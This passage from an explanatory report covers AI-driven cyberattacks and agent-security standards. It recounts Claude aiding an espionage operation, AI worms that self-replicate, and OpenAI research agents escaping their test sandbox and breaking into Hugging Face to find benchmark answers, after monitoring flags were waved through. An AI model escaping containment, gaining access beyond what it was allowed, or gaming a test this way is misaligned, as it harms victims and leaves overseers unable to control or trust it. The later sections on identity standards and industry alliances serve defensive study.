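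The last stage is extraction. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied the account details, created a hidden account for later use and sorted the data by intelligence value. This took two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to take. The sorting may matter more than the copying, because people are slow at reading stolen files, and attackers who can automate that work have less reason to limit how much they steal.

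Claude also made mistakes. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, and in November 2025 Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

By September 2026, Anthropic was describing a wider range of users. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, breaches connected to the criminal group ShinyHunters, and what CyberScoop calls an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. Reuters reports that in a majority of the operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack directly, often with people overseeing it. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, so the majority is weak evidence about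 cybercrime as a whole. Still, the students are a notable addition because the cases described a year earlier had featured a well-funded state group.

### Tests of what models can do

Criminals' success rates aren't public, so the best measurements of AI capability come from tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out an entire attack without help.

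In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. In later AISI testing, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, and succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

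Those results may not apply to real companies. The model started with access to the network, the designers had planted a chain of weaknesses for it to find, and nobody was defending the network, so the model didn't need to avoid detection.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, removes some of these advantages, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, through attack paths the designers had not intended. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so it measured what the models can do, and the public versions should refuse more of these requests.

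Safeguards of this kind don't protect anyone from open-weight models, because users can run these models on their own computers and remove the restrictions. In tests in 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by six to ten months. AISI reported in July 2026 that the gap had narrowed, but cautioned that the comparison did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, and the lag stays under a year, a model able to solve Zero Energy could be available to anyone with suitable hardware before the end of 2027.

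### A worm that brings its own model

Even a model well behind the best can be dangerous in the right harness. Researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions demonstrated this with a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with WannaCry, the worm that disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017. WannaCry always attacked the same way, so installing the right patch stopped it. The Toronto worm examines each machine it reaches and works out how to attack it.

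The worm uses an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When it takes over a computer with a suitable processor, it installs another copy of the model. Copies of the worm on weaker devices, such as internet-connected gadgets, send their prompts to the nearest machine that has the model. The attacker pays nothing for the extra computing, and no AI company can cut off the worm by closing an account.

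The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that they had seeded with common vulnerabilities. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm also used published security advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that had become public after the model's training ended.

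*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports related results on a simpler task. An agent had to break into a vulnerable web application and set up a working copy of a model and its harness on the computer hosting it. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, succeeded in 33% of attempts, the same rate as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, and its older Opus 4 in 6%.

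Neither experiment shows that such a worm could spread unnoticed through a well-run company. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no means of hiding, and it needed a week to take over about 20 machines, all with known kinds of weakness. WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of computers within days. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the Toronto experiment, concludes that the experiment is stronger evidence for adaptation than for stealth. The same review points out that familiar measures still stop the worm from spreading: dividing a network into separate parts, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and patching. However, defenders can no longer rely on one patch to stop the whole outbreak.

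### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its servers have to process files that strangers upload, and the attack came in through those files.

On Saturday 11 July an agent published a dataset that caused one of these servers to return files from its disk, including credentials. Agents then used a second flaw in the same software to run their own commands. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran code on 41 servers in all. They exchanged commands and results through datasets on Hugging Face's website.

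Using the stolen credentials, the agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of machines managed together, in under 13 hours. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they used one stolen key to modify a private source repository and propose a change. Nobody merged the change into Hugging Face's software. If someone had, the intruders might have been able to reach the company's users as well.

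Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. The daily counts in the table come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and the later dates come from Hugging Face and OpenAI.

| Date in July 2026 | Event | Recorded actions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Agents prepare a base outside Hugging Face | 3,779 |
| 10 | Agents research the target | 1,135 |
| 11 | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and begin to spread | 7,677 |
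| 12 | Agents reach the internal network and source code | 3,892 |
| 13 | Agents extract data and clean up; the last recorded action is at 14:14 UTC | 1,130 |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | |
| 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face find matching evidence | |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |
| 27 | Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline | |

On the busiest day, the agents averaged about five actions a minute for 24 hours. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed. The agents replaced each failed approach with another until something worked.

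Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then closed the flaws in its dataset software, removed the intruders from the affected clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution, tightened the rules on what may run on its clusters, brought in outside investigators and informed law enforcement. Finally, it changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the earlier alerting was too slow, since the agents had done most of their work over a weekend.

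Hugging Face used analysis agents to read the log of the attackers' actions and work out what had happened. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. It used an open-weight model because commercial models had refused much of the work. Unusually, the investigators also had some of the attacking agents' own logs. They recovered these while stopping the intrusion, from the outside base, a server that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured.

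The damage was smaller than the agents' access would suggest. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's finding that the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to tests of hacking ability. They also read some records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. One of its engineers, Adrien Carreira, told Forlini that the agents sent every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates the effect without causing it. A criminal with the same access would have had no reason to be so careful.

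### How the attacker turned out to be OpenAI

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent had carried it out but not which model the agent used or who was behind it. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, got in touch the next day to ask whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity in its research systems. The next day, its investigators found some Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. An OpenAI server name in Hugging Face's evidence further supported this.

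The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They broke out of OpenAI's isolated test environment and looked for the answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might store. An internal research model carried out most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI (2026) had reduced both models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

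Nobody directed the Hugging Face attack, so it belongs with what US agencies call SI control incidents, like the gym-booking assistant that broke the booking rules. It is still the best evidence so far of what an attacker's agents might do to a real company. In the espionage campaign of September 2025, the operators had to check Claude's claims and approve each major step. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents had no operator and corrected themselves well enough to reach what they were looking for.

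The case is a poor guide to ordinary crime because OpenAI had given the agents far more computing time than its products allow and had trained the research model to be unusually persistent. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and harness from its Codex product could cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original level. But criminals can write their own harness, and they would want a persistent model.

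SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's story as marketing until someone corroborated it, because an account of a model that escapes and hacks a partner also advertises how capable the model is. Hugging Face's timeline, published later, provides much of that corroboration. Hugging Face, the victim, reconstructed the attack from its own records as well as the agents' logs, and it had little to gain from making the intrusion look worse.

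### Does AI change defence in kind?

Security specialists largely agree on these facts but disagree about what they imply. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the intrusion as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. SANS Internet Storm Center replied, in effect, that the operator was new but used existing techniques.

The best argument that AI changes defence in kind is probably about cost. Attackers used to have to choose between hiring a skilled team to tailor an attack to one company, which was expensive, and using a worm to attack everyone in the same way, which was cheap but worked only on machines with a particular flaw. Guan and colleagues argue that AI removes this trade-off. The retailer may have been safe for years mainly because its customer list wasn't worth a week of an expert's time. That protection disappears if the same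 work takes a few hours of computing and ten minutes of a criminal's attention.

A worm that turns a public advisory into a working attack would also leave companies much less time to install patches. WannaCry and NotPetya, another destructive worm of 2017, both exploited a vulnerability for which a patch had been available for months. Companies that took several weeks to patch could reasonably expect to be ahead of most attackers. Patching offers no protection against flaws that nobody has reported yet, and the agents in the July incident found and used several such flaws.

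Speed also limits what human defenders can do once an attacker is inside. Suppose the retailer's security team works office hours, and an attacker's agents get in at six on a Friday evening. At the pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents would have administrator access by Saturday morning. At the pace of the Marimo case, they could have the database by seven on Friday evening.

The other side can point out that the individual steps were ordinary. The Chinese group relied mostly on open-source tools that security testers use everyday, and its custom software mainly connected them to Claude. At Hugging Face, the agents began with user credentials that people had accidentally made public, and most of what followed depended on credentials with overly broad access. SANS Internet Storm Center therefore recommends the usual remedies: least privilege, credentials that expire quickly, isolation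 of any system that runs untrusted code, and monitoring of the accounts that programs use. OpenAI similarly wrote of its own agents that such groups "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", although they make attackers considerably more capable.

SANS Internet Storm Center also supported its case by noting that the strongest models solved only about 10–20% of the tasks in tests such as ExploitGym, but this evidence has held up less well. OpenAI reported in August that its internal evaluations had left 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks unsolved by any model, so at least one attempt had succeeded on each of the other 700 (78%). These figures measure different things, since a model may need many attempts to succeed once, but one success is often enough for an attacker. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported a similar dispute in June, when sceptics accused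 Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. The Zero Energy results six months later make it harder to argue that the best models' abilities are mostly hype.

In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The centre wants companies to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). It also considers a risk assessment from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. None of the advice is new, as fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* points out, but the centre wants companies to follow it faster.

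Most of the disagreement may be over what "faster" involves. A company that patches once a month can't cut that to a few hours by asking the same people to hurry. It has to automate how it tests and installs updates, accept that some updates will break things, and give someone the authority to take a system offline at night. The remedies have stayed the same, but a company like the retailer would have to reorganise how it works to apply them this quickly. A large bank that already does most of this has less to change.

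The Hugging Face incident also suggests that partial defences protect less well than they used to. The company's defences stopped most of what the agents tried. A human intruder might have given up after the first few hundred failures, but the agents kept going, and they needed only a few of their thousands of attempts to succeed. This favours building several independent barriers over perfecting one. That is old advice too, though many companies have been able to neglect it without suffering harm.

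### Why nobody can count AI-assisted attacks

No one can count attacks with and without AI, though such a count would help settle the argument over how much AI changes. A stolen password works the same way whether a person or a model enters it, and the victim's logs record the login but not who or what decided to make it.

Investigators can sometimes infer the use of AI from an intruder's behaviour, as Sysdig did in May. Speed alone is weak evidence, because ordinary scripts are fast too. The thieves who robbed Binance moved the money in four minutes, and nobody outside the group knows whether a model helped them prepare. Investigators at Hugging Face had thousands of the agents' commands but could not tell which model had produced them. OpenAI had the models, the logs and a monitoring team, and it still needed matching credentials to link the intrusion to its models. Its monitoring had flagged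 unusual activity from the same test on 27 June, almost two weeks before the intrusion began, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

Companies that host models can see much more of how attackers use them than others can, because they can read the requests, which is why so much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. But Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and the 832 accounts in its study belong to people it caught. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, or on a victim's, sends no requests to a hosting company. These attacks are the most likely to be missing from the published figures, and they will become more useful to criminals as open-weight models improve.

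## The case for a shared, open framework across vendors

OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence about the July intrusion, and they worked out who was responsible only after comparing stolen credentials. Supporters of a shared framework expect many attacks on agents to be similar because, they argue, an agent depends on several suppliers and none of them sees a whole attack. Each supplier describes identities, permissions and events in its own format, so information is lost when it passes between products. Agreeing on common formats could prevent that loss, and pooling tools and findings as well would keep suppliers from solving the same problems separately.

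Most of this holds for the refund agent, but it makes a stronger case for common formats than for any particular alliance.

### How the argument fares on the refund agent

The retailer could drop some of its six suppliers and get the model, hosting, database, identity service and monitoring from one large cloud company. Those products would probably work well together, but the payment company would still be separate, and so would any agent that a customer uses to ask for a refund. Relying on one supplier also makes losing it more disruptive. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the statement that launched the alliance, warns about single points of failure and cites Hugging Face's trouble with commercial models in July as an example.

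No supplier sees the whole $900 attack, and the retailer can reconstruct it only by matching records from different companies. The model provider and the payment company use different request numbers in their logs, so if the agent issued 400 refunds that hour, an investigator may have to guess which model call led to which payment. A shared identifier would fix this. The harness would create it when the customer's message arrives, and every supplier would copy it into its own log. The suppliers would only have to agree on that one field and wouldn't need to see each other's data. Sending all six the full record would leave customers' receipts in more places for an attacker to find.

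Incompatible formats do more direct damage. Suppose the identity service records that the agent may refund up to $200, and only to the original card. The payment connector accepts an API key, a string of characters that identifies only the retailer. The connector's format has no field for these limits, so the payment company never receives them. An engineer can write a converter for this pair of products, but ten kinds of agent software and 200 services could need 2,000 converters. With a common format, each of the 210 products would have to support only that format.

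Kerravala (2026), in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*, argues that technologies spread much faster when they are open and interoperable, citing networking, internet telephony and mobile phones. These examples are good evidence that openness speeds adoption, but weaker evidence that it improves security. Email, for example, spread across the world on open standards that let anyone forge the sender's address.

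Pooling would help the retailer with problems that other shops have too. If another shop loses money to a doctored receipt and publishes a test for the weakness, the retailer can run that test the same afternoon. But no shared tool can give the agent the retailer's own policy on damaged goods.

The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) bases its case for pooling on the history of open-source software. The estimates it cites put open-source code in 76% to 99% of commercial codebases, and it argues that companies trust this software because anyone can inspect it and fix its flaws. But flaws in public code can still go unnoticed. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL encryption library, was in the code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Few people had the time or funding to inspect the library, and the flaw affected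 the websites that used it.

### How an agent proves who it is

Identity is the supporters' best technical example, because a credential is useful only if the company that receives it can read it.

Many agents today have no identity of their own. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes employees who hand their passwords to agents and engineers who give agents API keys that last for months. People often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where others can copy them. NIST wants companies to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

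SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for giving programs identities of this kind, and SPIRE is free software that implements it. Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity* considers it the most mature option available, and many companies already use it for ordinary programs. If the retailer and the payment company both supported SPIFFE, the refund agent could identify itself like this:

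1. SPIRE checks the machine that the agent runs on, for example by asking the cloud host for a signed statement about it.
2. The agent's harness asks for an identity. A SPIRE component on the same machine asks the operating system which program is making the request, and compares the answer with a description that the retailer's administrator registered earlier. Engineers call these checks "attestation".
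3. If everything matches, SPIRE issues a certificate that contains the agent's name and the retailer's, signed with the retailer's key. The certificate expires soon, often within an hour, and SPIRE keeps replacing it.
4. The agent presents the certificate to the payment company and proves that it holds the matching private key. The payment company checks the signature against the retailer's public keys, which the two companies have arranged to share.

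With this arrangement, nobody has to store a permanent password for the agent, so there is none for an attacker to find. But the certificate shows only that the retailer's refund agent is calling. The payment company also needs to know what the retailer has authorised the agent to do.

OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people connect one app to another without sharing a password, can handle an agent's authorization. The agent shows its certificate to an authorization server, which issues a short-lived token that records who the agent is acting for, which service may accept the token, and what the agent may do there. NIST lists several extensions that make these tokens more precise or harder to steal.

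| What the payment company needs to know | Mechanism | In the refund agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Which program is calling | SPIFFE certificate | The retailer's refund agent, on a machine that SPIRE has checked |
| Whether the caller stole the token | Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) | The token works only with a private key that the agent holds |
| What exactly the retailer authorised | Rich Authorization Requests | One refund of up to $200, for this order, to the original card |
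| Whether authority grew as agents passed the request along | Transaction Tokens, still in development | The payment agent gets no more authority than the agent that called it |

Proof of identity alone would let the $900 refund through, but the terms in the token would block it because the amount is too high and the card is wrong. This works only if the authorization server takes those terms from the retailer's rules and the order record. If it copies them from the model's request, it will issue a valid token for whatever refund the attacker wanted.

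DPoP also has a limit, and it might not have stopped the Binance thieves, who took a deployment token from an engineer's computer. Binding the token to a key inside that computer would have made it useless anywhere else, but the thieves also controlled the computer and might have used the token from there.

### What breaks without a common format

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, told NIST in March that failures between companies come from improvised lists of approved agents, unsigned descriptions of agents, keys exchanged by hand, and weak ways of withdrawing access. All four could easily occur at the retailer. Suppose an engineer emails the agent's key to the payment company, where someone adds "refund-agent" to a list. A month later, the retailer discovers a break-in and emails a replacement key. The payment company keeps accepting the old key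 until someone there reads that email.

The gaps get worse when agents call other agents. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post from the authorization vendor Permit.io, explains that existing OAuth methods can handle one agent calling one service. But if agent A calls agent B, which calls service C, then C often receives only B's credential, without the limits the original user set. At the retailer, the agent that reads customers' messages might have authority for $200 and the payment agent for $5,000. A payment company that receives only the payment agent's credential will apply the $5,000 limit. Permit.io sells tools for this, but people who work on the standards describe the same gap. King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026) write in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* that companies lack a common baseline for verifying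 another company's agents, delegating authority to them and withdrawing it. SPIFFE doesn't fill the gap either because, according to Forkast, it has no extensions yet for limiting what an agent may do or for recording a chain of delegation.

Customers' own agents are even harder to manage. A shopper's assistant might use the shopper's password to request a refund from a retailer. NIST points out that a company has little control over an outside agent's identity and may be unable to tell the agent from a person. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes that work as early.

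NIST's own project on agent identity does not aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions might, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The project began in February with a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper included questions as basic as what information an agent's identity should contain. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. The center has since published a summary of them and is still collecting comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

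Other parts of NIST's work have moved faster. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. On 27 October, it followed *Back to the Future* with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a post on the principles behind durable agent identity. Such principles are useful to a company building its own system, but the retailer and the payment company could both follow them and still issue credentials that the other can't read. To read each other's credentials, they need a protocol that sets out the exact fields and the exact rules for checking them.

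Most protocols of this kind come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and its work on agents is unfinished. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the question came up repeatedly at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco. Two established working groups discussed it, one on OAuth and one on identities for programs that run across several systems. A third session, on tracing how agents delegate to each other, was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF typically holds to gauge interest in forming a new group. The US government also has no unified system for establishing an agent's identity across its agencies, according to Doug Cossa, an official cited in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

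A common format would also create a privacy risk. Flanagan asks what identifying an agent reveals about the person using it. If a shopper's assistant carried the same identifier to every shop, the shops could combine their records and track the shopper. A pharmacy needs to know that an assistant has permission to place an order, but not that the same assistant booked a hotel yesterday. The people writing these protocols will have to decide how much each service learns, and that decision will be hard to change once thousands of products depend on it.

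The identity problem is therefore a strong argument for common formats. The retailer can't fix it alone, because the limits it sets have little effect if the payment company's software can't read them. The identity problem is a weaker argument for a new alliance, because the IETF, the OpenID Foundation and the maintainers of SPIFFE were already writing the formats. They mainly need vendors to provide engineers to finish the work and to build products that use it.

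### From Google's framework to two coalitions

Google published its Secure AI Framework in June 2023. Its six broad principles included extending a company's existing threat detection to its AI systems and automating defences. Other companies could adopt the principles, but the framework still belonged to Google.

The following year Google helped found a group with a wider membership, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) reports that it started on 18 July 2024 under OASIS, a non-profit that hosts shared technical projects. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA were among the other founders. CoSAI began with three workstreams. One was to develop a list of common vulnerabilities and a scorecard for monitoring AI systems, another was to help companies decide which protective measures to invest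 in, and the third was to deal with software and models from outside suppliers.

None of the three was specifically about agents, which few companies used in 2024. CoSAI later added a fourth workstream, on secure design patterns for agentic systems, which produced *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). The paper sets out core principles for agent identity. Version 1.0 is dated 20 March, four months before the next coalition appeared. Because the paper is only guidance, a company still has to find or build software that follows it.

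The Open Secure AI Alliance wants to supply the software. NVIDIA and its partners announced the alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation's chief executive called it "NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance". The foundation listed 37 partners on the day of the announcement, including itself and NVIDIA. By 4 August there were more than 120, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). They include technology firms, as well as banks and payment companies such as Capital One and Visa.

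The Open Secure AI Alliance divides an agent into seven layers and describes each in one line. The table applies these layers to the refund agent.

| Layer | What it does | In the refund agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model & Inference | Reasons and generates output | The model reads the receipt and writes a request |
| Agent & Context | Plans, uses memory, selects tools, delegates | The agent looks up its notes on the customer and chooses the refund tool |
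| Guest Harness | Orchestrates work and requests an action | The retailer's harness sends the request to the payment connector |
| Policy, Identity & Governance | Verifies state; applies rules, budgets and approvals | A policy service checks the agent's identity and the $200 limit |
| Enforcement | Allows, narrows or blocks the action at the affected system | The payment company refuses to pay a different card |
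| Containment & Recovery | Isolates, removes access, stops, rolls back | Staff cancel the agent's credentials and reverse the bad refunds |
| Trusted Foundation | Provides hardware identity, isolation, protected keys and evidence | A chip guards the signing key and records which software started |

The alliance's most useful idea here is to put enforcement in the affected system. The harness only requests an action, and the affected system decides whether to carry it out. An attacker who fools the model, or even takes over the harness, still has to get past a check that neither the model nor the harness controls. The rule about the original card works the same way. It also depends on cooperation between vendors, because the payment company has to perform the check on terms the retailer sets.

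The members' tools do many different jobs. For identity and permissions, the computer maker HPE contributes to SPIFFE and SPIRE, the login company Okta offers code that gives agents identities, and Amazon offers Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what. Red Hat's asago turns written policies into rules for a running system. Microsoft's PyRIT helps testers attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, and its MDASH uses several agents to look for software bugs and prove that an attacker could exploit them. Uber has contributed a system for detecting and responding to suspicious behaviour by agents, and Hugging Face has contributed Safetensors, a file format for models that can't carry hidden programs. NVIDIA has contributed NOOA, a research framework meant to make an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace.

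### What the alliance has delivered

The alliance's members have made a useful collection of tools, but much of the software existed before the alliance, so a list of their contributions overstates how much of the work is new.

| Item | What exists |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE/SPIRE, Cedar, PyRIT, Strands Agents (Amazon's toolkit for building agents), Safetensors | Working software that was public before July 2026 |
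| NOOA | Code that NVIDIA released with the launch, for research use |
| Grok Build, a coding agent from SpaceXAI | Published source code; at launch, SpaceXAI only planned to release the weights of its Grok models |
| Tools from Okta, Palo Alto Networks, Red Hat and Uber | Contributions that members presented at the Black Hat security conference in August |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | A proposal for exchanging incident reports, open for comment since 4 August |
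| The seven-layer stack | A one-line description of each layer |

SAFE is the only request for comments on the alliance's website. The site has none for identity, logging or enforcement, the areas where the retailer's suppliers most need to agree. A specification for the Enforcement layer, for example, would define what information the payment company should expect with each request and what it should send back when it refuses one.

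*Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a related effort, the Open Agent Safety Platform, which NVIDIA introduced in September. The platform combines controls on a running agent with optional hardware monitoring, so it covers several of the seven layers, but it comes from one company. In November, OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's older group for open-source security, announced new members and more resources on AI security (OpenSSF, 2026). The alliance invites its members to work with OpenSSF on shared standards, but not everything either group publishes is joint work.

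Four months is a short time to write a standard, but it is long enough to publish a draft. The SAFE proposal, for example, came out eight days after the launch.

### Objections to the alliance

Muncaster (2026) noted the absences the day after the launch in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had still not joined by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE, and none of them is on the longer list of partners that NVIDIA has since put in its launch statement. The list includes Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025. The three absent companies make the strongest public models, so there is a good chance that one of them supplies the retailer's model. That company would have a copy of the hidden line in the receipt and could search for the same wording in other customers' requests.

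The alliance can reply that most of its layers don't depend on who made the model. A payment company can check a SPIFFE certificate and a spending limit whether the request came from Claude, GPT or an open-weight model. NVIDIA also says defenders need both closed and open models.

That reply is convincing for identity and enforcement, but much weaker for spotting an attack that hits many companies at once, because model providers are in the best position to notice one.

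A second complaint is that the alliance began without a plan that outsiders could hold it to. The launch statement contains no release schedule and no reference architecture (a worked design showing how the parts fit together). The retailer would therefore have to work out for itself whether rules from Red Hat's asago can run in Amazon's Cedar, and whether either can read an identity from Okta. Open-source projects do often start with code and agree on a design later, and the Linux Foundation praised NVIDIA for contributing "working code, and not just thoughts about the need for safety". But if members' tools need custom converters to work together, the alliance will have recreated the problem it set out to solve.

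The members also have their own interests. NVIDIA sells the processors on which companies run open models. Okta, which contributed identity code, has sold a product for managing agents' identities since April, according to Forkast. The launch statement calls on policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets and warns against blanket restrictions on them. The Linux Foundation also defends distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A company may want better agent security without taking a side in the dispute over open models.

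Commercial motives don't make the software worse, and anyone can check published code. The companies that stayed out have interests too, since they sell access to closed models. Still, the alliance could more easily become a neutral home for standards if it kept its technical work separate from its lobbying, since a payment company can adopt SPIFFE without taking a position on open weights.

The last objection is that too many of these groups already exist. NIST, the IETF, the OpenID Foundation, the FIDO Alliance, CoSAI and the Open Secure AI Alliance are all working on agent identity in some form. Eight of the 14 CoSAI founders that SiliconANGLE named in 2024 have also joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, so they are funding both. Large firms can send people to every meeting, but the retailer's security team can't, and it may struggle even to decide whose advice to read.

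Supporters can answer that the groups do different jobs: the IETF writes protocols, NIST writes guidance, CoSAI publishes design patterns and the alliance collects code. The overlap does little harm if they all build on the same specifications, and to some extent they do. NIST recommends SPIFFE as a starting point, and the alliance promotes it too. The danger is that each group develops its own way of recording delegation, which no existing standard has settled.

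Before the retailer signs a contract with a payment company, it can ask whether the company accepts short-lived agent identities, enforces a limit on each order and stops honouring a credential within minutes of its withdrawal. These capabilities matter more to the retailer than how many alliances the company has joined, so the retailer doesn't have to choose a group.

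## The case for extending existing security standards

The retailer had a security programme long before it had a refund agent. It manages staff accounts, divides its network, keeps logs and pays an assessor to check some of this every year. Public standards bodies argue that the retailer should extend that programme to cover the agent instead of building a second one, and most of the organisations that answered NIST's request for advice agreed.

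### An agent is still software

The refund agent acts through an account, sends requests over a network and leaves records. The retailer's staff already know how to suspend an account, block a connection and search a log. Joint guidance issued in April by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends that an organisation manage agents' risks within its existing security model, according to GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The guidance relies on methods such as layered defences, access management and continuous monitoring, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals.

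The incidents so far give this view considerable support. Most of the flaws reported in OpenClaw lay outside the model's context. Both the Binance theft and the Hugging Face intrusion depended on credentials with too much access, and existing standards include guidance against granting such access.

Extending existing standards is also more practical, because current controls already have owners, budgets and assessors who know what evidence to ask for. A separate regime for agents would have to set all of these up from scratch, and its rules might conflict with current ones. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, makes a similar point about emergencies in *Thought for the week* (2026): many organisations have response plans tested in exercises and real attacks, but few have updated them for AI. Updating these plans would take much less work than writing new ones.

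### How an overlay works

NIST's main catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, contains more than 1,000 controls and optional enhancements. US federal agencies must use it, and many private companies choose to. An organisation applies only part of the catalogue to each system. It starts from one of three baselines, depending on how much harm a failure of the system could do, and then adjusts that baseline to its own circumstances.

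An overlay is a ready-made set of adjustments for one kind of system. It can add or remove controls, fill in values that the catalogue leaves open (such as how often to review accounts), and explain what a control means in an unfamiliar setting. NIST's overlay for industrial equipment is a useful precedent. One control in the catalogue locks a screen after a period without activity. The overlay advises against this where an operator may have to respond at once, because typing a password would delay the response to a problem such as an overheating boiler.

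NIST's August 2025 concept paper proposed five overlays for AI, covering generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers. A company that uses NIST's catalogue of security controls could add the single-agent overlay to its existing baseline and keep the same control numbers, so its assessor would not have to learn a new scheme.

### Least privilege for a refund agent

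The catalogue's control for least privilege, AC-6, covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users". The refund agent is such a process, so the control applied to it even before there was guidance specific to agents. But a company could satisfy the wording and still leave the agent exposed. The table shows what an overlay might add. The third column is an illustration, not NIST's text.

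| Part of the control | For a refund clerk | Possible addition for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
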